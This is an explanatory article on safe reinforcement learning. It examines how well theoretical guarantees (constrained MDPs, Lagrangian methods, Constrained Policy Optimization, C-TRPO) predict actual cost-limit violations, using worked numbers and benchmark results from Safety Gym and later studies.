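# How well theoretical guarantees in safe reinforcement learning predict real-world safety

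## What a safety guarantee in reinforcement learning says, and how to test it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score well. Engineers have used it to play Go at a superhuman level, control robots and tune language models to human preferences. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it suits tasks in which good behaviour is easier to judge than to produce.

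Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and some of their errors can do harm. An agent that has never met a staircase may learn about staircases by falling down one, which is harmless in a simulator but can cause real damage in a building. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that tries to limit such harm during training, after it, or both. Many of its algorithms come with a proof that, under stated conditions, harm stays below some figure or the agent needs no more than some amount of data. The proof is about a mathematical model, so experiments are needed to find out whether a robot or a chatbot behaves as safely as the proof suggests. The answer depends first of all on which quantity the theorem bounds.

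### Reward, cost and the limit

A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which an agent picks its next action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, divided into steps. Cost is a number, separate from reward, that records unsafe events. For example, a warehouse delivery robot whose episodes last 1,000 steps might earn reward for each parcel it drops off and incur a cost of 1 at every step it spends within half a metre of a person. Episodes under the same policy usually differ because people move around differently each time and the policy may choose actions at random. Researchers therefore work with expected reward and expected cost, the averages over all the episodes the policy could produce.

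The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action taken. The problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, R(π) its expected total reward per episode, C(π) its expected total cost per episode, and d the cost limit, which a human sets. Variants give later steps less weight or add several costs, each with its own limit.

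A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a limit, the designer states the requirement directly but still has to write the cost function. Ray and colleagues report the criticism that constraints therefore only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. They reply that engineers can learn costs from human data, just as they learn rewards. If the warehouse robot's cost function ignores forklifts, a proof about expected cost has no bearing on collisions with them.

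Altman also showed that the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose actions at random. Suppose a fast route through the warehouse has an expected cost of 50 and a slow one has a cost of 0. Under a limit of 25, the robot earns the most reward by choosing between the routes at random with equal probability. This policy meets the limit exactly on average, but each trip on the fast route has an expected cost of twice the limit.

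### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train under a limit is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian method attaches a weight λ, never below zero, to cost and works with the combined quantity

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

While λ stays fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each step pays its reward minus λ times its cost. After each round of training the algorithm compares measured cost with the limit and adjusts the weight:

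λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)),

where α is a small step size. With a limit of 25 and α at 0.01, a policy whose episodes cost 75 on average raises λ by 0.5, and one whose episodes cost 5 lowers it by 0.2. Kushwaha and colleagues read λ as the price of breaking the constraint; a high final value means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to keep cost down. In a CMDP with a suitable λ, the policy that maximises L also solves the original problem, if need be as a mixture of several policies.

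The penalty weight lags behind the agent's behaviour. It keeps rising as long as cost exceeds the limit, so it is too high by the time cost falls back within the limit. It then drifts down until cost exceeds the limit again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to this overshoot. Their remedy, borrowed from control engineering, adjusts the weight according to the current excess and its trend as well as its accumulated past. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes oscillation as a widely recognised problem of methods with a single weight. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm, avoids a running weight by computing a new penalty at every update.

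### Which policy, how much harm, how surely

The safety guarantees of two algorithms can differ greatly, for example in which policies they cover. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) record whether each algorithm has a guarantee during training and whether it has one after learning has converged. Among the listed algorithms that learn by acting and limit expected total cost, only DOPE has both. Several have a guarantee only after convergence. The Lagrangian versions of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), two widely used algorithms that have no safety constraint in their original form, have neither.

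Guarantees for training are scarce because an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings cannot find out that an action is unsafe without trying it, a limit noted in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024). A proof that every policy is safe from the first episode therefore needs extra assumptions, such as a safe policy that the engineers supply at the start.

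Many proofs about Lagrangian methods apply to a mixture, which draws one policy at random from all those that training produced, but engineers usually deploy only the last policy. If half of the policies have an expected cost of 0 and half have an expected cost of 50, the mixture has an expected cost of 25 and meets a limit of 25. The last policy could still have an expected cost of 50.

Theorems also differ in how much harm they rule out, and stricter constraints usually lower the reward a policy can earn. Under strict feasibility, the returned policy has expected cost at or below d; under relaxed feasibility, it may exceed d by a small margin ε. Other theorems bound the chance that an episode contains any unsafe step. The most demanding constraints in the catalogue of Wachi and colleagues hold at every step with probability 1. They suit torque limits on a robot arm, where exceeding the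 limit once can ruin the hardware. Engineers often enforce them with a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous action before it takes effect.

Most guarantees hold "with probability 1 − δ", but δ can refer to two different risks. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026), δ is the risk that learning fails and returns a bad policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy meets the limit on average, though single episodes can still go badly. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) uses δ for the risk in each episode. A policy is (1 − δ)-safe if the agent stays within the safe states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.01, the first guarantee allows up to a 1% chance that training returned a bad policy, while the second allows up to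 a 1% chance of an accident in every episode the policy runs.

### What an average hides

Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends too close to a worker, and its average cost per episode must not exceed 25. If it never comes near anyone in 39 episodes but spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth too close to a worker, its average cost is 1,000 divided by 40, or 25, so the policy satisfies the constraint. A policy that spends 25 steps too close to a worker in every episode also satisfies it. Chen and colleagues criticize CMDPs in general for allowing violations in every episode as long as their amount stays within the threshold.

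Measured costs show the same thing on a smaller scale. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread of episode costs for six methods on Car Goal, a simulated driving task. The 90% quantile is the cost that nine episodes in ten do not exceed.

| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (no constraint) | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
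| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian (penalises the worst episodes) | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté (tracks the remaining cost budget) | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The mean cost in every row would meet a limit of 25, but about one in ten CPO episodes had a cost of 53 or more, over twice that limit. Stooke and colleagues' PID-Lagrangian method had a lower mean cost than CPO but a higher extreme. These figures were collected during training and include early, poorly performing policies, so a finished policy might have fewer high-cost episodes.

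An expected-cost limit can nevertheless control the risk in each episode if it is tight enough. Let cost be 1 at each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Score each episode 1 if anything unsafe happened in it and 0 if nothing did. That score never exceeds N, because an episode with any unsafe step has at least one. The averages must then stand in the same order:

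P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

The chance of any unsafe step in an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. If cost counts unsafe steps, limiting the expected cost to 0.01 per episode therefore keeps that chance at or below 1%. Chen and colleagues express the same condition as a share of safe steps, which must average at least 99.999% in an episode of 1,000 steps.

The reverse does not hold, because E[N] equals P(N ≥ 1) multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in episodes that have any. If the robot, once too close, typically stays there for 50 steps, a limit of 0.01 on E[N] forces the chance of an incident down to 1 in 5,000, fifty times stricter than the intended 1%. This extra caution reduces reward. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the policy class can represent any policy, the loss is at most about δ times the optimal weight λ of the tighter problem, so it is small when the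 constraint is easy to meet.

With an expected-cost limit of 25, the same inequality gives an upper bound of 25 on the probability that an episode contains an accident. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no probability exceeds 1, so the bound is true but gives no information about how likely an accident is.

### Adding up violations over training

A theorem about training has to combine many policies, one for each episode, into a single figure. Write πₖ for the policy in episode k and K for the number of episodes. One way is to add up the signed differences between expected cost and limit:

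signed total = Σ (C(πₖ) − d).

The other counts only the excesses:

positive-part total = Σ max(0, C(πₖ) − d).

Suppose a policy's expected cost alternates between 50 and 0 from one episode to the next, and the limit is 25. After 1,000 episodes, the signed total of deviations from the limit is zero, because each safe episode cancels an unsafe one. The positive-part total, which counts only the amounts over the limit, is 500 times 25, or 12,500. The signed total can therefore hide harm, since a robot that strikes a worker on one run does not undo the injury by keeping extra distance on the next.

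Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta drew attention to this "cancellation of errors" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). They bounded the positive-part total for algorithms that solve a linear program before each episode. For Lagrangian algorithms, which most practical systems draw on, they could bound only the signed total, and they left open whether a stronger bound was possible.

The weakness was in the algorithms as well as the proofs. Müller and colleagues ran the standard Lagrangian-type algorithm on small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety pulled against each other. The algorithm kept crossing the safety limit for as long as they ran it. A larger learning rate made the swings faster but did not change their size. When they added regularisation, extra terms that damp the swings, the policy settled down. The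 standard algorithm did better than the regularised one on the signed total but worse on the positive-part total.

Müller and colleagues proved that, for the damped algorithm, the positive-part total grows no faster than K to the power 0.93, times a constant. Because this is slower than K, the share of episodes with a violation of any given size must shrink towards zero, but it may shrink very slowly. Reducing the bound on the average violation tenfold would take roughly a hundred trillion times as many episodes. The algorithm did better than this in the simulation. Later proofs have come closer to practical use. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) aim for a stricter limit than the real one and relax the margin as the agent learns, which keeps the positive-part total almost constant however long training lasts. They have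 in mind uses like automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) gives a guarantee for the total that allows cancellation, then modifies the algorithm to give a bound on the positive-part total that grows with the square root of K.

Signed totals remain in use, including in the 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, though the choice matters less there because their main theorem is about the final policy. Experimenters use similar measures. Ray and colleagues measure safety over training by the cost rate, which is total cost divided by total steps, and acknowledge that a run with wide swings in cost can score the same as a steady one. The positive-part total can also miss unsafe behavior. Each of its terms is still an expected cost, so the policy with one disastrous episode in forty adds nothing to it.

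### Four questions for comparing a theorem with an observation

Testing a safety guarantee requires answering four questions separately, because a guarantee can do well on one and badly on another. Did the premises hold? Did the measured value exceed the bound? How large is the ratio of the bound to the measured value? Does the bound rank methods or problems correctly?

A guarantee's premises are the assumptions its proof needs. Common ones are a finite set of states, exact estimates of cost, a correct model of the environment, a safe policy to start from, or the existence of some policy that meets the limit with room to spare (the Slater constant measures how much room). The algorithm's settings can also be premises. The proof by Müller and colleagues requires a particular step size and amount of damping, but they found these so pessimistic that any benefit took a great many episodes to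 appear. They plotted results for hand-tuned settings instead. The curves are good evidence about the tuned algorithm, but the theorem does not strictly apply to it.

A cost above the bound does not contradict the theorem if one of its premises failed. If all the premises held and the cost clearly exceeded the bound, there is an error in the proof, the code or the measurement, unless the run belongs to the fraction δ in which the theorem allows the bound to be exceeded. Getting a clear result takes more data than one might expect. To support the claim that accidents happen in at most 1% of episodes, at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 episodes in a row without one. A policy that has accidents in 5% of episodes would still complete 30 in a row without one about a fifth of the time.

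A bound can hold and still be too loose to be useful. If theory caps expected cost at 500 and the robot's measured average is 5, the ratio of the bound to the measurement is 100. If an episode has 1,000 steps and the cost per step is at most 1, any bound of 1,000 or more is vacuous because no experiment could exceed it. A worst-case bound has to hold for the hardest problem in its class, so the ratio can be large for an easy problem even when the mathematics is careful. Many theorems state only how a quantity grows and leave out constant factors, so someone has to work out the constants before computing a ratio.

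Loose bounds can still be useful for choosing. If theory overstates the cost of every method a hundredfold, the ratios are terrible and the order of the methods is perfect. Rank correlation measures agreement of this kind. One lists the items in order of the predicted value, lists them again in order of the measured value, and compares positions. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (n(n² − 1)),

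where n is the number of items and D the difference between an item's two positions. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite ones and near 0 when the orders have nothing to do with each other.

In this example, which compares six methods on Car Goal, mean cost is the predictor and the 99% quantile of cost is the outcome. Sauté, CVaR-Lagrangian and CPO have the same rank on both measures. TRPO-Lagrangian moves by one place, the vanilla method by two and PID-Lagrangian by three, so the squared differences add up to 14 and ρ is 0.6. Mean cost is a weak guide to extreme cost here, and with so few methods, a random ordering would give a ρ at least this high about one time in eight.

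A worst-case bound that depends only on the number of states, actions and steps is the same for every problem of that size, so it cannot rank those problems by how dangerous they are. Ranking them requires an instance-dependent bound, which a theorist computes from the properties of the particular problem. This usually requires knowing a lot about the problem before the agent starts learning.

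## Constrained Policy Optimization: a limit on violations at every update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) was an early attempt to limit the expected cost of every policy that training produces, including large neural network policies. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* as the first general-purpose algorithm of its kind. They had in mind cases like an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product, where some of the movements it tries could damage the factory or injure nearby workers.

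At each update, CPO runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and uses the results to choose the next policy. The cost limit applies to the next policy, but all the data come from the current one. Measuring every candidate's cost directly would mean running unsafe candidates too, so CPO predicts a candidate's cost from the current policy's data. Its main theorem bounds the error of that prediction.

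### Predicting the cost of a policy before running it

CPO discounts future costs by multiplying each one by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps into the episode and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps into the episode counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. In this section, C(π) is the expected discounted cost of policy π.

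The prediction relies on a quantity called the advantage. A(s, a) is the extra cost to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the current policy π afterwards, compared with following π from the start. For a warehouse robot close to a person, driving forward has a positive cost advantage and stopping has a negative one. If π′ is the new policy, the change in cost is exactly

C(π′) − C(π) = (average of A(s, a) under π′) / (1 − γ).

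The average covers the states that π′ would visit and the actions it would take there. Those states are unknown until π′ runs, so CPO instead uses the states that π visited and the actions π′ would take in them. This prediction is accurate for very small policy changes because the two policies visit nearly the same states.

For larger changes, Achiam and colleagues bound the error in terms of how differently the two policies act. Let T be the average total variation distance between their choices of action, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The two policies' distributions over visited states can then differ by at most 2γT/(1 − γ). The division by 1 − γ is there because one different action can put the agent on another path for the rest of the episode. Let ε be the largest effect in any single state:

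ε = max over s of |average of A(s, a) when π′ chooses a|.

Multiplying the difference in visited states by ε, and dividing by 1 − γ again to turn a per-step average into a total, gives

prediction error ≤ 2γεT/(1 − γ)².

### The trust region and Proposition 2

CPO keeps T small with a trust region, a set of policies close to the current one. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. At each update CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that has

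- a predicted cost of at most d, the cost limit
- an average KL divergence from the current policy of at most δ.

A standard inequality then keeps T at or below √(δ/2). Putting this into the error bound gives the paper's Proposition 2:

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where πₖ₊₁ is the policy after update k. The symbols δ and ε have nothing to do here with the failure probability and the feasibility margin for which other theorems use them.

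The permitted excess does not accumulate across updates, because CPO measures the current policy's cost again each time and aims for the original limit d. However, the proposition applies only if the trust region contains a policy whose predicted cost meets that limit. This is always true when the current policy is safe, because the algorithm could leave it unchanged, but there may be no such policy after a large violation.

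### The bound in numbers

Suppose δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. Then √(2δ) is about 0.141 and γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so the permitted excess is about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous.

The bound is even looser with the settings from the original experiments, where Achiam and colleagues used a γ of 0.995 and a δ of 0.01 throughout, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. The table shows the permitted excess for both values of γ, and the δ that would reduce the excess to 1.

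| γ | δ | Permitted excess if ε = 1 | Largest possible discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 100 |
| 0.995 (as in the experiments) | 0.01 | 5,600 | 200 |
| 0.995 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 200 |

The value of ε depends on the task and the update, and the paper reports no measurements of it. With the experimental settings and a limit of 10, the bound drops below 200 only if ε is less than about 0.034. Switching to the new policy for one action would then change the expected future cost by no more than 0.034 in any state. The trust region limits the average change over the states the agent visits, which does not ensure such a small ε, because ε is a maximum over all states, including ones the agent hardly ever reaches.

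The smaller values of δ would make learning extremely slow. CPO's policies in these experiments drew actions from a normal distribution. If its standard deviation stays fixed, a δ of 0.01 allows the mean of a single action to move by about 14% of the standard deviation in one update, while a δ of 5 × 10⁻⁹ allows about 0.01%. Moving the policy the same distance would therefore take roughly 1,400 times as many updates, and each update in the experiments used 50,000 or 100,000 steps of new data.

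This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it holds ε at 1, while ε shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one. If ε shrinks in proportion to the step size, a δ of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ would be enough at γ = 0.99, and the steps would be about 37 times shorter instead of 1,400 times. An engineer would need to know ε in advance to rely on this.

Before introducing CPO, Achiam and colleagues derive an update that adds a penalty to the predicted cost for divergence between the new policy and the old one. If the first policy is within the cost limit, this update keeps every later policy within it and never lowers expected reward. They say its steps would be too small in practice, so CPO replaces the penalty with a trust region of fixed size and no longer guarantees that every policy stays within the limit.

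Later work had the same problem with other kinds of constraint. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) seeks to satisfy constraints in individual states with high probability. The coefficients from its theory often lead to very small steps, so it uses a trust region instead. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same problem for an algorithm that limits average cost per step. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO's analysis to a different constraint and notes that its bound also loosens as γ approaches 1, unless the trust region shrinks to match.

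### From the theorem to the code

Proposition 2 is about an exact solution to the update problem, computed from exact costs and advantages. Neither is available for a neural network with thousands of parameters. In the code, one update goes as follows:

1. The algorithm runs the current policy and estimates its cost, the advantages and the KL divergence from the sampled steps.
2. It replaces the predicted reward and predicted cost with straight-line approximations around the current parameters, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one.
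3. It solves this simpler problem. The solution includes a penalty weight on cost, which CPO computes from scratch at every update.
4. It checks the proposed policy against the sampled estimates and shortens the step until the predicted cost meets the limit. This is a backtracking line search.
5. If the simplified problem has no solution because the current policy is too far over the limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step that only reduces cost and ignores reward.

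The line search corrects some of the error from the straight-line approximation, but it uses the same sampled data as the rest of the update. If the estimates from that data are wrong, a policy can pass the line search and still exceed the limit. Proposition 2 also does not cover recovery steps, so its guarantee does not apply when the agent is already unsafe.

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, name three sources of error in CPO: sampling, the approximations in step 2, and the conjugate gradient method, which CPO uses to avoid inverting a large matrix. They write that because of these errors CPO must take extra steps to recover from violations, which is often difficult. Their own algorithm, FOCOPS, first finds the best update among all possible policies and then fits a neural network to it. The policy found in the first stage satisfies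 the same worst-case formula as CPO's. For equal values of δ, γ and ε, the formula therefore gives no reason to prefer either algorithm, though they behave differently in practice.

In the more complex environments of the original work, a common method of estimating cost advantages greatly overestimated how steeply cost would change with the policy's parameters, which led CPO to take unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues fixed this by changing a parameter of the estimator after testing three values.

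"Constrained Policy Optimization" also adds a safety margin, called cost shaping, as a practical precaution against errors that the theorem leaves out. The agent incurs a cost of 1 for being in an unsafe state, and the algorithm adds the estimated probability of entering such a state within the next 5 or 20 steps. A small neural network, retrained at every update, estimates this probability. The shaped cost is never lower than the true one, so a policy that keeps it within the limit also satisfies the original constraint. The added term also raises the cost before the agent reaches an unsafe state.

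### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues trained simulated agents on two tasks. In Circle, an agent earns reward for running around a large circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a band narrower than the circle. The band has no walls, so only the cost discourages the agent from leaving it. In Gather, an agent earns 10 points for each apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, and the humanoid did only Circle.

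| Experiment | Seeds | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Cost in the main graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 5 | Shaped |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 10 | Shaped |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | Shaped |
| Point-Gather | 5 | 15 | 0.1 | True |
| Ant-Gather | 10 | 500 | 0.2 | Shaped |

CPO's average cost moved almost directly to the limit in all five experiments and followed it almost exactly in the two with the point mass. TRPO, which had no constraint, exceeded the limits, so the limits restricted what the agents could do.

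Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimization, a Lagrangian method whose penalty weight carries over from one update to the next. They gave both methods the same trust region and reported the better of two learning rates for the penalty weight. Primal-dual optimization usually satisfied the constraint by the end of training but often overshot or undershot the limit along the way. In Ant-Circle, cost stayed near the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and cost rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust. Starting the weight at 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

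CPO also did better than fixed penalties. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost produced agents with very high costs, while a penalty of 5 produced agents that never learned to earn reward.

Four of the five main cost graphs show the shaped cost, so they are a conservative guide to true cost, but they describe CPO with an added safety margin. In a separate test that measured true cost on Ant-Circle and Ant-Gather, CPO nearly satisfied the constraint without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining error. The trust-region update therefore seems to be the main reason CPO kept cost close to the limit in these two tasks.

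The measured costs were far below the theoretical maximum. In Point-Gather, the map contains eight bombs, so no episode can cost more than 8, while the formula permits an excess of 5,600 if ε is 1. This bound is also vacuous, so the experiments cannot test whether the proof is correct, but they show that CPO's predictions of cost were much more accurate than the worst case allows. The formula must cover problems in which one unusual action leaves the agent in the worst possible states for the rest of the episode, but a simulated ant that pushes slightly harder with one leg usually ends up in nearly the same place.

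The graphs show averages over 5 or 10 seeds, so a run above the limit can cancel out one below it. An average that stays close to the limit is therefore weaker evidence than a count of how many policies in each run exceeded the limit.

The comparison with Lagrangian methods was also inconclusive. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Achiam described the experiments again and added that the story was "complicated" and needed further analysis. The thesis also covers Safety Gym, a benchmark he released with Ray and Amodei in 2019, which exposed CPO's limits.

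### C-TRPO: a trust region of safe policies

CPO's trust region can include unsafe policies. The cost limit is a separate constraint, and it has no influence on an update until the trust region reaches the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, argue that this late influence, together with noisy estimates, makes CPO swing back and forth across the limit. Their algorithm, Constrained TRPO or C-TRPO, changes the measure of distance between policies:

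distance = KL divergence + β × barrier.

The barrier term penalises policies for approaching the cost limit, and the positive number β sets its strength. In the ideal version of the algorithm, the distance from the current policy becomes infinite at the limit, so the trust region, which has a finite radius, contains only safe policies.

One barrier that Milosevic and colleagues propose is −ln(1 − r) − r, where r is the share of the remaining safety margin that an update is predicted to use up. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, r can be at most about 13.5%. If the limit is 25 and the current expected cost is 15, the next update may raise the predicted cost by at most about 1.35, and the one after that by at most about 1.17. The steps keep getting shorter, so the predicted cost approaches the limit but never reaches it. The experiments used a related function that performed better. *CSPO* (2026) calls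 C-TRPO's updates near the limit conservative but stable.

As β approaches zero, C-TRPO's update becomes CPO's. Larger values of β make the algorithm more cautious about raising cost, but values above 1 began to reduce reward in a test with a simulated ant.

C-TRPO would never violate the constraint if training began with a safe policy and every update were solved exactly. An exact update requires the expected cost of each candidate policy, which CPO could not measure either. C-TRPO therefore predicts this cost from old data, as CPO does, and uses linear and quadratic approximations. If the policy leaves the safe set, a recovery step reduces cost and ignores reward. In the experiments, recovery continued until cost fell to 80% of the limit, which kept the policy from immediately leaving the safe set again.

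Milosevic and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound for the practical update. It has the same form as CPO's but replaces δ with a smaller number, δ minus β times the barrier. This bound is tighter but still not useful at ordinary settings. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that smaller number would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to bring the permitted excess down to 1.

Another of their theorems rules out violations entirely, but it applies to a policy that changes continuously instead of in separate steps. It also assumes a finite number of states and actions, exact gradients and a policy class flexible enough to represent any policy. They infer that C-TRPO will stay safe if its steps are small enough and its estimates accurate enough. They don't quantify how small or how accurate, and they leave the effect of limited data to future research.

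In practice, C-TRPO exceeded the limit on all eight simulated tasks that Milosevic and colleagues tested. They trained it on each task with five seeds and 10 million steps each, and added up the cost above the limit over training, without subtracting anything when cost fell below it. The total ranged from about 105 for a running "half-cheetah" to about 6,300 for a car that had to reach buttons.

The new trust region still seems to help. C-TRPO without the 80% rule had a lower total excess across the eight tasks than CPO with the rule added, so the rule alone does not explain the improvement. Milosevic and colleagues also tested how much C-TRPO depends on accurate cost estimates by adding random noise to them in a task with a simulated ant. The total excess rose with the noise, but the final reward fell only slightly, so someone watching only the reward would have had little warning that the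 agent was becoming less safe.

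## Safety Gym and later benchmarks: do algorithms with stronger guarantees violate less?

CPO has a bound on the cost of every policy it produces, while Lagrangian methods have no such bound during training. If the bound matters in practice, CPO should break its cost limit less often, or by less. Researchers can check this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing algorithms under the same rules. Safety Gym, released in 2019, was the first benchmark for constrained learning with complex simulated robots. There, CPO broke the limit far more than the Lagrangian methods did. In later tests, CPO broke the limit more than Lagrangian methods on some kinds of task and less on others.

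### Safety Gym

A Safety Gym task puts one of three robots in a cluttered area. Point can turn and drive on a flat surface, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. In Goal tasks the robot must reach a series of marked spots, in Button tasks it must press whichever button the simulator highlights, and in Push tasks it must move a box to a marked spot. Depending on the task, the robot must also avoid hazards (circles on the ground), fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each pairing of robot and task has a level 1 version with some unsafe elements and a level 2 version with many, giving 18 constrained environments with names like PointGoal1 and CarPush2. The simulator generates a new layout for every episode, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

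A step costs 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They recorded average return (the total reward per episode), average cost per episode, and the cost rate over the whole of training, which is at most 0.025 in a run that keeps to the limit on average. To combine results from different tasks, they compared every method with PPO, which ignores cost. Their measure of violation at the end of training is

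normalised violation = max(0, C − 25) / (C_PPO − 25),

where C is the method's average cost and C_PPO is PPO's. A method within the limit scores 0, and one that exceeds it by as much as PPO scores 1. If PPO's episodes cost 125 on average, for example, a method with an average of 75 scores 0.5.

The table shows averages over the 18 environments, with three training runs in each. Return and cost rate are also relative to PPO.

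| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed only about two fifths of PPO's excess cost, while the two Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. CPO earned more reward, but Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that meets it.

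However, the Lagrangian methods did not learn to walk safely. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned none of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian about 5%, so their costs were low because the robots accomplished almost nothing. CPO earned 55% of PPO's return but exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than PPO did. The Point tasks are a better test because driving is easy to learn. On those tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return with a violation of 0.014, and CPO matched PPO's return with a violation of 0.353.

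Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to errors in its approximations and inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier test environments. They acknowledged that their results contradicted the 2017 comparison, which Achiam had also co-written. They left out cost shaping, but the omission probably explains only part of the difference in results, because CPO had nearly satisfied the constraint without cost shaping on two of the 2017 tasks.

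These results do not contradict CPO's theorem, because its premises do not hold here and its bound is vacuous at ordinary settings. But choosing CPO over a Lagrangian method because CPO has a bound would have led to more violations.

### Counting unsafe policies instead of excess cost

The ranking changes when we count how many policies break the limit during training. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, counted these policies on the 12 Goal and Push tasks. Their method, LBPO, starts from a safe policy and adds a penalty that grows without bound as an action nears the edge of a set that theory shows to be safe. They also tested SDDPG, an earlier method that projects actions back into such a set. The table averages their results over the four tasks for each robot.

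| Method | Unsafe policies, Point | Unsafe policies, Car | Unsafe policies, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 53% | 54% | 56% |
| CPO | 59% | 51% | 0% |
| SDDPG | 56% | 43% | 0% |
| BACKTRACK | 69% | 66% | 4% |
| LBPO | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Over all 12 tasks, 37% of CPO's policies and 54% of PPO-Lagrangian's were unsafe. All three methods with a guarantee for training (LBPO, SDDPG and CPO) did better than PPO-Lagrangian, as one would expect from their theorems. But CPO's advantage came entirely from the Doggo robot, with which its final policies earned at most 1.4% of PPO's return. With the Point and Car robots, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had about the same share of unsafe policies.

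The figures for PPO-Lagrangian are all close to one half. If a method's cost swings evenly around the limit, half its policies exceed the limit, so it does badly on this measure even if its average excess is tiny. This may be why PPO-Lagrangian looked much safer in the 2019 results. It is harder to explain why CPO's violations with Doggo were worse than PPO's in one study and absent in the other. Sikchi and colleagues trained for 20 million steps, a fifth as many as Ray and colleagues used for Doggo, and a robot that has not yet learned to walk will rarely reach anything dangerous.

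Sikchi and colleagues used a baseline called BACKTRACK to study recovery steps, and concluded from their tests that CPO's safety comes mostly from its recovery rule. CPO's theorem does not cover recovery steps, so if this conclusion is right, the theorem applies to a part of the algorithm that contributes little to its safety.

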